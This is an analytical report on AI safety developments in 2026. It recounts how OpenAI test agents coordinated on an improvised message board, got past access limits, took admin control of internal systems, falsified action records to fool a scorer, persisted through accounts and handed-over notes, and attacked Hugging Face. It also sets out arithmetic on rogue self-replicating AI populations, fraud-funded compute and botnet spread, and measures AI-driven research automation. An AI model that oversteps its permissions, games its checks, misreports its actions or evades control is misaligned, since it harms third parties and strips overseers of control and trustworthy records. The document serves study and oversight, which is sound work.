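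In the early hours of July 12, a large share of the attacking agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Nobody at OpenAI did this deliberately. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect that some unrelated process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. OpenAI noticed nothing until July 19, by which time agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

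It had received earlier warnings, as its reports make clear:

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents for it | |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents took administrator control of an internal service, and one created a lasting account on it | Staff traced an alert to the test, and those on call advised that it could continue |
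| July 4–7 | Heavy use by agents crashed the service | OpenAI took it offline, replaced it and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Agents got back onto the internet and built a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| July 19–21 | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI detected this, began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and published its role |

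Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In June, responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using an internal service as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff saw no need to end the run. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

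According to the May entries, the first notes came from ordinary training tasks, which weakens the explanation that a hacking test naturally produces hacking. A few days earlier, an agent working on a spreadsheet needed linked documents it had no permission to reach, and it tried and failed to get internet access through the same internal service. The agent that left the note on May 12 was looking for a protein database. As with the unsolvable ExploitGym problems, the agent couldn't finish these tasks by permitted means.

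### Whether the agents copied themselves or tried to persist

None of the 16 events in OpenAI's timeline is the copying of a model's weights. The agents had little need to copy weights, because OpenAI was already running tens of thousands of them. They lacked contact with one another, which the message board provided.

The agents persisted in other ways. One created an account that would have outlasted its run. OpenAI erased the first message board when it replaced the damaged service in early July, but agents in the next round of tests had a new one within about a day. The agent that started the main board had a limited computing budget left, so it gave its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which went on to direct hundreds of others. A project can therefore outlive the agents that began it even if no model is copied, as long as the notes survive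 and somebody keeps starting new agents.

The agents showed little attachment to their own runs. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One agent announced a risky experiment and never reported back. Another was reluctant to give up its large remaining budget, but after others urged it on, it decided that its own prospects were already close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This behavior is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, some noted that they had lost access and decided to wait.

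### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had AI tools label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. In 97 cases, the agent wanted information about the scorer or access to it. In 89, it also wanted a solution to its task or a record of someone else's attempt. Shared access to computers and accounts came up in 66 cases, and helping other agents in 21. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

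They conclude that learning how to trick the scorer mattered more than stealing answers, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. The difference is small, since nearly every agent in the sample had both aims, and in both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation, had a similar impression. Fortune (2026) reported in July that he said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do, with some caution.

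Confusion over instructions explains much less here than it did in the shutdown tests. The instructions clearly required agents to use only the specified weakness or fail. The agents discussed this rule at length and worked hard to appear to obey it. Many also recognized that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized," but added that it might still lead to a solution. Another told itself not to harm a real company's systems and paused. A fellow agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline.

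When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined the attack. This is the most worrying number in the investigation, because it suggests that the objections many of them raised in their own reasoning hardly affected what they did. Their decisions were not independent, though, because nearly all of the agents were running on the same model and they were reading each other's messages. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate with other agents in some settings, so a message from another agent may have looked to them much like an instruction.

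Training probably made things worse in another way. OpenAI found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model, as did attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the tools. Some of this cheating earned rewards, so training reinforced it. Carlsmith pointed out this weakness in machine learning, which selects for good scores but leaves the objective behind them uncertain. OpenAI calls the behavior reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The usual example is a boat in a video game that learned to circle around collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

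Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, login details and information that might be useful to the group later. Bostrom predicted this kind of resource-gathering, and the closest match in the older theory is Omohundro's chess robot, which breaks into other machines to pursue a harmless goal. The agents' behavior is also far from a plan to take power from people. In the cases the investigators saw, even the agents that altered their records wrote only about deceiving the automatic scorer, never humans. This is limited comfort, because people would read those same records to find out what had happened.

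### Staged tests and real incidents as evidence

Researchers can change one sentence in a staged test and run it again, which is how Palisade and Google DeepMind discovered how much the results depended on the wording. Nobody can do this with the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had deactivated the research model and encrypted its weights, so Wijk and colleagues had no access to it and couldn't test whether a line such as "leave other companies' systems alone" would have prevented the attack.

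Real incidents avoid the main weakness of staged tests, which is that the scenario's writer chooses the temptations. OpenAI did not plan for its agents to find each other, and nobody hinted that they should attack a real company. The harm was also real, so their actions can't be dismissed as a reaction to a made-up story. The setting was still unusual, because the agents had orders to hack something, many had tasks they couldn't complete, and they ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe, and the outside investigators think the filters for hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the actions. This is reassuring for customers, but less so for the most capable models, which a company has to run and test before releasing them.

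Incidents are also a poor guide to how often something happens. Only a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched ever used the message board, but nearly all of those established on it joined the attack, and the two figures give very different impressions of how common the behavior was. People outside a company also hear about only some incidents. Hugging Face announced this one before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents, and the events of May and June became public because of it. If the agents had stayed within OpenAI's internal systems, the public might never have learned of them. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the behavior isn't peculiar to OpenAI.

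The investigation was more independent than a company's account of itself, but OpenAI set limits on it. The company chose the dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, although they say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment, only free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In July, shortly before it agreed to these terms, METR had called for fuller investigations that would cover both questions. It acknowledged that these could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports.

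The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the assistants lied to them, but say they can't rule it out.

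The agents' reasoning is better evidence of their motives than it might have been. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but seemed to assume that nobody would check their reasoning, so they had little need to disguise it. Future models may not make that assumption.

### OpenAI's response

After the incident, OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, locked away the research model, and began work on stricter isolation, tighter control of model weights and more automatic monitoring of its agents' reasoning. It called the incident a "warning shot" and said it would slow the growth of its models' abilities where its safeguards needed time to catch up.

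Delaying a training run is expensive for an AI company, so it is more convincing than a statement of concern. But a delay helps only if the company uses it to change what training rewards, because the cheating in this case began during training and became more frequent as training went on. Monitoring also has limits. In June, two weeks before the attack, an alert led OpenAI's staff to the right test, but the people on call let the test continue.

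## How large a self-copying AI population could grow before it was stopped

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it noticed them. If copies were running on rented or stolen hardware around the world, nobody could shut them all down at once. People would have to find and remove the copies faster than they spread.

### METR's model of a rogue population

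METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) describes a scenario in which a model's weights are stolen, carelessly leaked or deliberately released, and agents run on them without answering to anyone. The agents earn money, spend it on computing power to run more copies, and hide from the authorities. METR thought such a population might reach thousands or even millions of human-equivalents, each doing as much mental work as one person.

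The income could come from honest online work or from crime. METR's main example was a fraud called business email compromise, in which someone poses as a supplier or an executive and persuades a company to pay into the wrong account. METR estimated that agents capturing 5 percent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could buy gaming chips from ordinary shops, work through shell companies, or rent computers under false identities. If they spread their chips over many hidden sites, the authorities would struggle to find them all.

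At $2 an hour, a data-centre chip costs about $17,500 a year, so $200 million in fraud income would rent roughly 11,000 chips for a year. If each chip ran one agent as productive as a person, the population would equal about 11,000 people. If each ran twenty such agents, it would equal over 200,000. The fraud income could therefore fairly easily support a population at the lower end of METR's range. Reaching millions would require much cheaper AI or much more money.

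METR found no decisive barrier to any of this, mainly because human criminals already get past each obstacle. But a plan with many steps can still be unlikely to work, even if no single step is certain to fail. If each of four obstacles stopped half of the attempts that reached it, together they would stop about 94 percent.

Several of METR's assumptions look different two years later. In November 2024, a month before the Fudan results, agents' ability to install copies of themselves was still mostly hypothetical. Agents can now break into a prepared target and install a copy there. A population could also start without anyone stealing weights, because some of the models that have copied themselves in tests are open-weight. The July intrusion makes it easier to believe that a company could lose track of its agents for days, although those agents were trying to pass a test rather than to operate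 independently.

The fraud income looks less secure. If a capable model is free to download, human criminals can use it to run the same frauds, and banks can use similar models to catch them. Both would reduce the income rogue agents need to rent their chips. A population that earned less per chip than the rent would shrink even if nobody was trying to stop it.

### What two million hijacked devices could run

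Agents could steal computing power instead of renting it. Criminals already do this with botnets, which are networks of hijacked, remotely controlled devices. The Kimwolf botnet included more than 1.8 million Android devices, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, and Anthropic used it for comparison in its October post on replication without data centres.

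Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech account of the post, reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of about that size could hold about 133,000 copies of a model. The fleet's combined computing power would equal at most about 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. A Russian article, *Anthropic предупреждает*, makes the same comparison, equating more than two million devices with 40 AI chips.

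These figures fit the experiment in which Anthropic ran one model across 15 television boxes. Each box had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so the model had to be split among all 15. Two million boxes would make about 133,000 such groups. At the measured 0.39 tokens per second per group, the fleet would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. That is equivalent to 1,300 for each of the 40 chips, a believable speed for an H100 serving many requests at once.

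Anyone could rent forty chips at $2 an hour each for about $700,000 a year, a tiny part of the fraud income in METR's example. The data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in Memphis in 2024 started with about 100,000 H100s, 2,500 times as many, and matching it would take around five billion television boxes.

At 52,000 tokens per second, the fleet could still do a lot of damage. It could write about nine million short messages a day, which is plenty for fraud. It would be much worse at tasks that require one agent to think hard for a long time. Each copy would produce only about 34,000 tokens a day, including its reasoning and commands, and adding more copies wouldn't make any of them faster or smarter.

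Household devices are only one possible source of computing power. Cybernews quotes the Anthropic researchers as saying that replication might instead involve "a powerful cyber model that breaches datacenters at a high pace", or a model that obtains computing credits through scams. Either would make the 40-chip estimate irrelevant, because a few hundred stolen data-centre chips would provide more computing power than the largest of these botnets. But The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that the experiments did not demonstrate autonomous replication through commercial data centres. Owners of expensive chips also have more reason than owners of television boxes to watch for unauthorised use.

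### Lessons from Mirai

The best evidence on how quickly people can clean up household devices comes from Mirai, a worm that appeared in 2016. It scanned the internet for cameras, routers and similar devices and tried their default passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that the worm infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and later peaked at about 600,000. Michael Bailey, one of the critics in Bonifacic's article on self-replicating AI, co-wrote that study.

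*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied 220 customers of one medium-sized internet provider. The provider put some infected customers in a "walled garden", which cut them off from most of the internet and showed them instructions for cleaning their devices. Among those customers, 92 percent of Mirai infections were gone within 14 days. In its advice on defence, the Russian article wrongly gives this figure as the cleanup rate for the whole Mirai botnet.

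Quarantine seems to have caused the improvement, since customers who received only an email did no better than those who received nothing. But Çetin and colleagues found that between 58 and 74 percent of infections disappeared among people who had not been notified, and that few customers whose devices had been cleaned became infected again. They could not fully explain either result. One probable reason for the first is that Mirai was stored only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it.

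An AI worm might be harder to remove. If it saved its files to permanent storage, it could survive a restart, and the owner of a television box might have no practical way to delete it. *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*, a later trial with 177 customers, notes that providers can offer only generic instructions because they usually don't know which kind of device is infected. Whatever the worm's abilities, a provider that detected it could still quarantine the whole household.

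### Growth against removal

A population of copies grows if new copies appear faster than people remove old ones. Suppose the population would double every T days if nobody interfered, and defenders remove a constant share r of it per day. Then its growth rate is

ln 2 / T − r

where ln 2 is about 0.693. If 92 percent of copies disappear in 14 days, 8 percent remain, so e^(−14r) = 0.08 and r is about 0.18 a day. The growth rate is then above zero only if T is less than about 3.8 days.

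The table starts with 1,000 copies and follows them for 30 days, with an unlimited supply of devices.

| Doubling time without removal | Copies after 30 days, no removal | Copies after 30 days, removal of 0.18 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 33 million | 146,000 |
| 3 days | 1 million | 4,600 |
| 5 days | 64,000 | 290 |
| 7 days | 20,000 | 90 |

This illustration is not a forecast because it applies a removal rate from one provider's quarantine to a hypothetical worm. But it shows how sensitive the outcome is to speed. Defenders who would eliminate a worm whose population doubles every five days would fail to contain one that doubles every two days.

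Zhou and Freeman expect their replicator to double in "days", which could be shorter or longer than the break-even time of 3.8 days (92 hours). According to Centrum.cz, the smaller of two models took 28 to 51 hours to set up the software to run a model, and the larger took 71 to 150 hours. The smaller model looks fast enough, but these times leave out finding a device, breaking into it and recovering from failures.

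Failed attempts could slow copying enough for the quarantine to contain it. At first, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 45 percent of its attempts at this setup. When each generation passed notes on what had worked to the next, the rate rose to between 61 and 84 percent. If an attempt takes 51 hours, each new copy takes about 113 hours at a 45 percent success rate, which is too slow to outrun the quarantine, and about 61 hours at 84 percent, which is fast enough. The notes also let copies inherit improvements, which most computer viruses cannot do.

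Losing any one box can also stop a model spread over 15 of them. If defenders remove each box at a rate of 0.18 a day, a group of 15 loses one about every nine hours. The model would have to keep finding replacements to stay running, and at 0.39 tokens per second it could do little reasoning between losses.

The calculation also overestimates how well defenders would do because it treats every device as equally well defended. Suppose that providers quarantine infected customers in half of the world's households, nobody removes copies from the other half, and copies spread at random between the two. A population that would double in five days without removal would then double about every seven and a half days, whereas it would shrink if all the providers acted. Copies from the places with the weakest defences would keep reinfecting the rest. Çetin and colleagues report that over 87 percent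 of infected household-type devices were in broadband networks, so containment would depend heavily on internet providers that have little to gain from quarantining customers.

A self-copying AI population can't grow exponentially for long, because it runs out of devices it can infect. Defenders can therefore also limit its size by making devices harder to enter. Britain, for example, has banned default passwords on connected products. Such a ban would have stopped much of the spread of Mirai, a worm that could only break in by trying a list of default passwords. But an AI worm might find another way in.

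### Taking down a network without a centre

Defenders often seize the servers that a botnet's operators use to control it instead of removing infections one at a time. KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) describes a recent example. In November, Google announced that it had taken legal action to shut down the domains and servers behind a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes. The boxes came from the factory with malicious software that rented out their owners' internet connections. Experts involved in the operation said it would probably also cut the botnet's access to more than 10 million other devices.

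This would not work against a worm in which every copy can carry on alone. That independence is Zhou and Freeman's main reason for thinking such a worm would be hard to stop, and it is a good one. Lacking central control also has disadvantages for the worm. A human operator can send a correction to a million devices in an afternoon, but copies without a central controller have to pass improvements along slowly and may compete for the same devices.

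Ordinary botnets can come back after a takedown. Help Net Security's *Infected TV boxes in BADBOX 3.0 rent out their owners' home internet* (2026) traces one family, BADBOX, through three versions. Researchers saw the first on 74,000 devices in 2023, and the second reached more than 10 million in 2025. The third, which researchers disrupted in November 2026, reused parts of the earlier two and kept backup copies of its software in several places. People kept BADBOX going because it made money, and they could rebuild whatever defenders destroyed. To recover the same way, an AI population would need the skill to rebuild itself, or human partners who profited from it.

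### Amodei's warning and its critics

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet" within a year. The Russian article says he gave a range of six to twelve months and put the possible damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The post by Zhou and Freeman a month later was an early attempt to explain how this could happen.

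Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) cites cybersecurity experts who object that models are too big to move around efficiently and couldn't get enough computing power to operate independently.

The objection about size is the weaker one. A model with 26 billion parameters takes up about 13 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to half a byte, as is often done on small hardware. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second could send that in about an hour and a half, which is short compared with days of setup. The worm could also download the weights from a public website. But the model's size would make the copying easier to spot. In one month, a BADBOX 3.0 repository delivered about 483 gigabytes in 367,000 requests, or little more than a megabyte each, so the model would be about ten thousand times as large as the average download.

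The objection about computing power is much stronger, and Anthropic's own estimate of 40 chips supports it. The objection makes it hard to see how hijacked household devices alone could support large numbers of highly capable agents, though it doesn't rule out a persistent worm, which might need very little computing power.

Ciaran Martin, the former British cybersecurity chief, thought the post exaggerated and said that running a small model on cheap televisions "does not a security crisis make". He is right about the experiment alone, but Zhou and Freeman were arguing from a trend. A rebuttal would have to show that small models will stop improving or that real devices are much harder to infect. Zhengxiong Li's worry is about containing a future version of the worm.

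Georgetown researcher Jessica Ji took the possibility seriously because of three months of revelations about rogue AI, but she said "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger conclusion. Amodei's version is harder to defend, because "the entire internet" goes far beyond anything in the tests. Even BADBOX 2.0, with 10 million devices, reached less than one percent of the billions online. An AI worm would have to infect far more devices than the most successful criminals have, including phones, laptops and company servers that are mostly better protected than an off-brand television box.

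### Persistence, harm and political control

A worm can persist for years without doing much harm. Old copies might turn up on neglected devices long after most people had forgotten about them, as still happens with ordinary computer viruses. The Anthropic researchers quoted by Cybernews want people to prepare for "a world where they are here to stay". In that world, people would have lost control of those copies but would still be running everything else.

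Harm doesn't require persistence either. In October 2016, attackers used Mirai to overwhelm a company that helps browsers find websites, and many Americans couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for much of the day. The damage was serious, but it ended within hours and gave the attackers no authority over anyone. A worm that damaged hospitals or power grids could kill people in the same short time. Hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be a disaster, but a government that survived it could still pass laws and send out engineers.

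Infecting a large number of devices doesn't automatically bring political control, which requires the power to make people obey or to stop them from acting. Botnet operators have had access to devices in millions of homes for years without gaining control over the people who live there. An AI population would need something it could trade for power, such as money, secrets or control of systems that a country can't do without. It might threaten to disable a power grid, or offer its services to a government that wanted an advantage over its rivals. A worm that only copied itself might lack both the ability to plan such actions and a goal that called for them.

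At the top of METR's range, the population would be millions of agents as capable as skilled professionals. They could do research, run companies and perhaps design weapons, and they could look for human allies in many countries at once. But they would need a large share of the world's good chips, because 133,000 slow groups of television boxes could not run them. Most of those chips are in data centres that people own, power and repair. People could still cut the power to those data centres if they knew which ones to cut and were willing to lose whatever else was running there.

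## How far AI systems already build their successors

A model that copies itself produces more agents of the same ability. More capable agents have to come from AI research, which the leading companies do as their ordinary business, on chips they own or rent.

I. J. Good expected machines that design their own successors to set off an intelligence explosion, but he didn't work out how much harder each improvement would be than the last. If the second improvement takes ten times as much work as the first, and the improved machine works only twice as fast, progress slows even though no human is holding it back.

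The modern version of the argument includes attempts to measure this, and it doesn't depend on a single brilliant machine. In this version, a company runs many copies of a model as researchers, and the copies find ways to get more work out of the same chips. Those chips can then run more researchers, or better ones.

### The arithmetic of the feedback loop

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. Cumulative research input is all the effort ever put into raising it. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative input doubles. If A is efficiency and I is cumulative input, then A is proportional to I^r.

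Suppose AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and r is 0.8. Doubling efficiency then requires multiplying the cumulative research input by 2^(1/0.8), or about 2.38, so each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work as the one before. But the AI systems run on the software they improve, so each doubling also lets them do twice as much work per day. The next doubling therefore takes 2.38 ÷ 2, or about 1.19, times as long.

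For any r, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, the answer is about 0.89, and the doublings come faster and faster. The dividing line is r = 1.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) if the first takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 6.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 1.6 years |
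| 2 | 0.71 times | 10 months |

The starting speed matters as much as r. Ten doublings take 6.3 years if r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, and about as long if r is 0.8 and the first doubling takes three months. For several years, then, growth with an r above 1, often called an explosion, could look much like growth with an r below 1, often called a fizzle.

Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. At 0.4, each doubling would take 2.8 times as long as the last, so progress would soon become very slow. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, while estimates for computer vision are around 1.4. All of these estimates come from periods when companies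 were adding researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to progress. Nobody knows whether r is above 1 for research on building new AI systems.

The formula also assumes that:

- AI systems do every part of the research, including choosing what to work on
- twice as much AI labor produces twice as much research
- nobody has to wait for experiments or training runs
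- r stays constant, although it must eventually fall as software approaches whatever limits exist

The first assumption is false today because people still do part of the research, so doubling the efficiency of AI less than doubles the research input. If it raises the input by 41 percent (half a doubling), r has to be above 2 before progress speeds up by itself. The share of the research that AI now does therefore matters a great deal.

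### What the developers measure

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This is the share of lines added to the production codebase that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders have also said 90 percent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure probably understates Claude's share of production code, because the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines are machine-generated rather than written by humans.

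In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the figure measures lines of code and not their quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold figure probably overstates the gain in research speed, though some of his colleagues dispute his analysis. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and reading results, faster coding can raise output only so far. For example, if coding used to take half of an engineer's time, instant coding would only double output. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken at least seven eighths of the time. It is more likely that engineers now write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing when coding was slower. Some of that code is useful,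 but it can't be worth as much per line.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is a newer measure, meant to cover all of research. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI can do large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

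According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work carries risk and that no standard method exists.

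The rise from under 1 to 26 percent may overstate how much the work changed. A task counts as led by Claude once it moves from AL3 to AL4, so a modest improvement can reclassify many similar tasks at once. Well over 60 percent of the work was still at AL3 in August, just below the threshold, so the next figure could jump again for the same reason.

The index also does not convert directly into research speed. If the tasks Claude led had once taken 26 percent of researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Help with the other tasks would add to that.

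OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) announced that the company had, by its own measurements, met its target of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher that can advance the field under human supervision.

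By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day worked by a person in the research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* is right that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total includes time agents spend on tasks they fail at.

OpenAI also used an automated classifier to check whether agents succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. This fits OpenAI's definition, which includes human direction, but some people might hesitate to call work automated when it needs that much help.

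### What people still choose

At both companies, people decide which problems to work on and which results to believe. Very little of the text that OpenAI's coding agents produced in August was high-level planning, though use of the agents had grown since January for every kind of research work.

AI systems perform best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was.

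In a broader experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen a problem with a clear numerical score, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Many research problems have no such score, and deciding what to measure is often the hardest part of the work.

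Anthropic tried to test judgment more directly. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's answer better 51 percent of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64 percent of the time.

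Those were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The test, which again used a Claude model as the judge, is decent evidence that newer models have better judgment than older ones, but weak evidence that they could replace the people they learned from.

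Anthropic answers this objection by arguing that brilliant ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That seems broadly true of recent years. It implies that AI could speed up research a great deal without being good at choosing problems, though people would still choose the direction.

### What outsiders have found

Kirgis and co-authors ran a small test of this in July 2026, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge work on their own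 questions harshly. Still, the agents fell short where the companies' own accounts suggest they would.

METR published a much larger check on November 5, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic's data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI.

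METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

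METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though it thought other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. If the 80 percent guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old rate.

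The number warrants caution because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a small news site, reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4.

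METR put little weight on informal October polls in which employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had already criticized the small sample and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report. People who work 12 times faster at one part of a job may also spend more of their day on the other parts.

The largest problem is that outsiders can't check most of the work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others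 go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to take a good deal on trust.

Anthropic also has mixed commercial incentives when it reports how fast its AI development is accelerating. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear about rapid progress. Yet METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

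### Whether the loop sustains itself

In September, two months before METR's report, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. It estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration in its technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher partly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. The estimate relies on so few recent models that each new one can change it noticeably.

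Cunningham and co-authors also concluded in September that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's finding is consistent with this, because better tools can make a company work twice as fast without producing still better tools at an increasing rate. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them and less through fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that this might change soon.

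In a self-sustaining loop, the pace of progress would keep rising, for example from twice the old rate to three times and then five times, without a matching increase in staff or chips. One year of scores isn't enough to distinguish the start of such a rise from a single increase to a new, steady pace.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same report much more pessimistically. He points out that the estimate went up when METR added unreleased models, and that a prominent forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is a fair criticism of people who expected less. But he bases his suggestion that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away on what he calls a naive extrapolation, which assumes that moving from assistance to autonomy is no harder than the earlier steps.

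### Chips, experiments and training time

If a company uses more chips to run AI research agents, it has fewer left to test the agents' ideas. OpenAI acknowledges that compute limits progress and may limit it more as other obstacles disappear. Its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any time since it began counting in January 2025, but it also had far more chips than before, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

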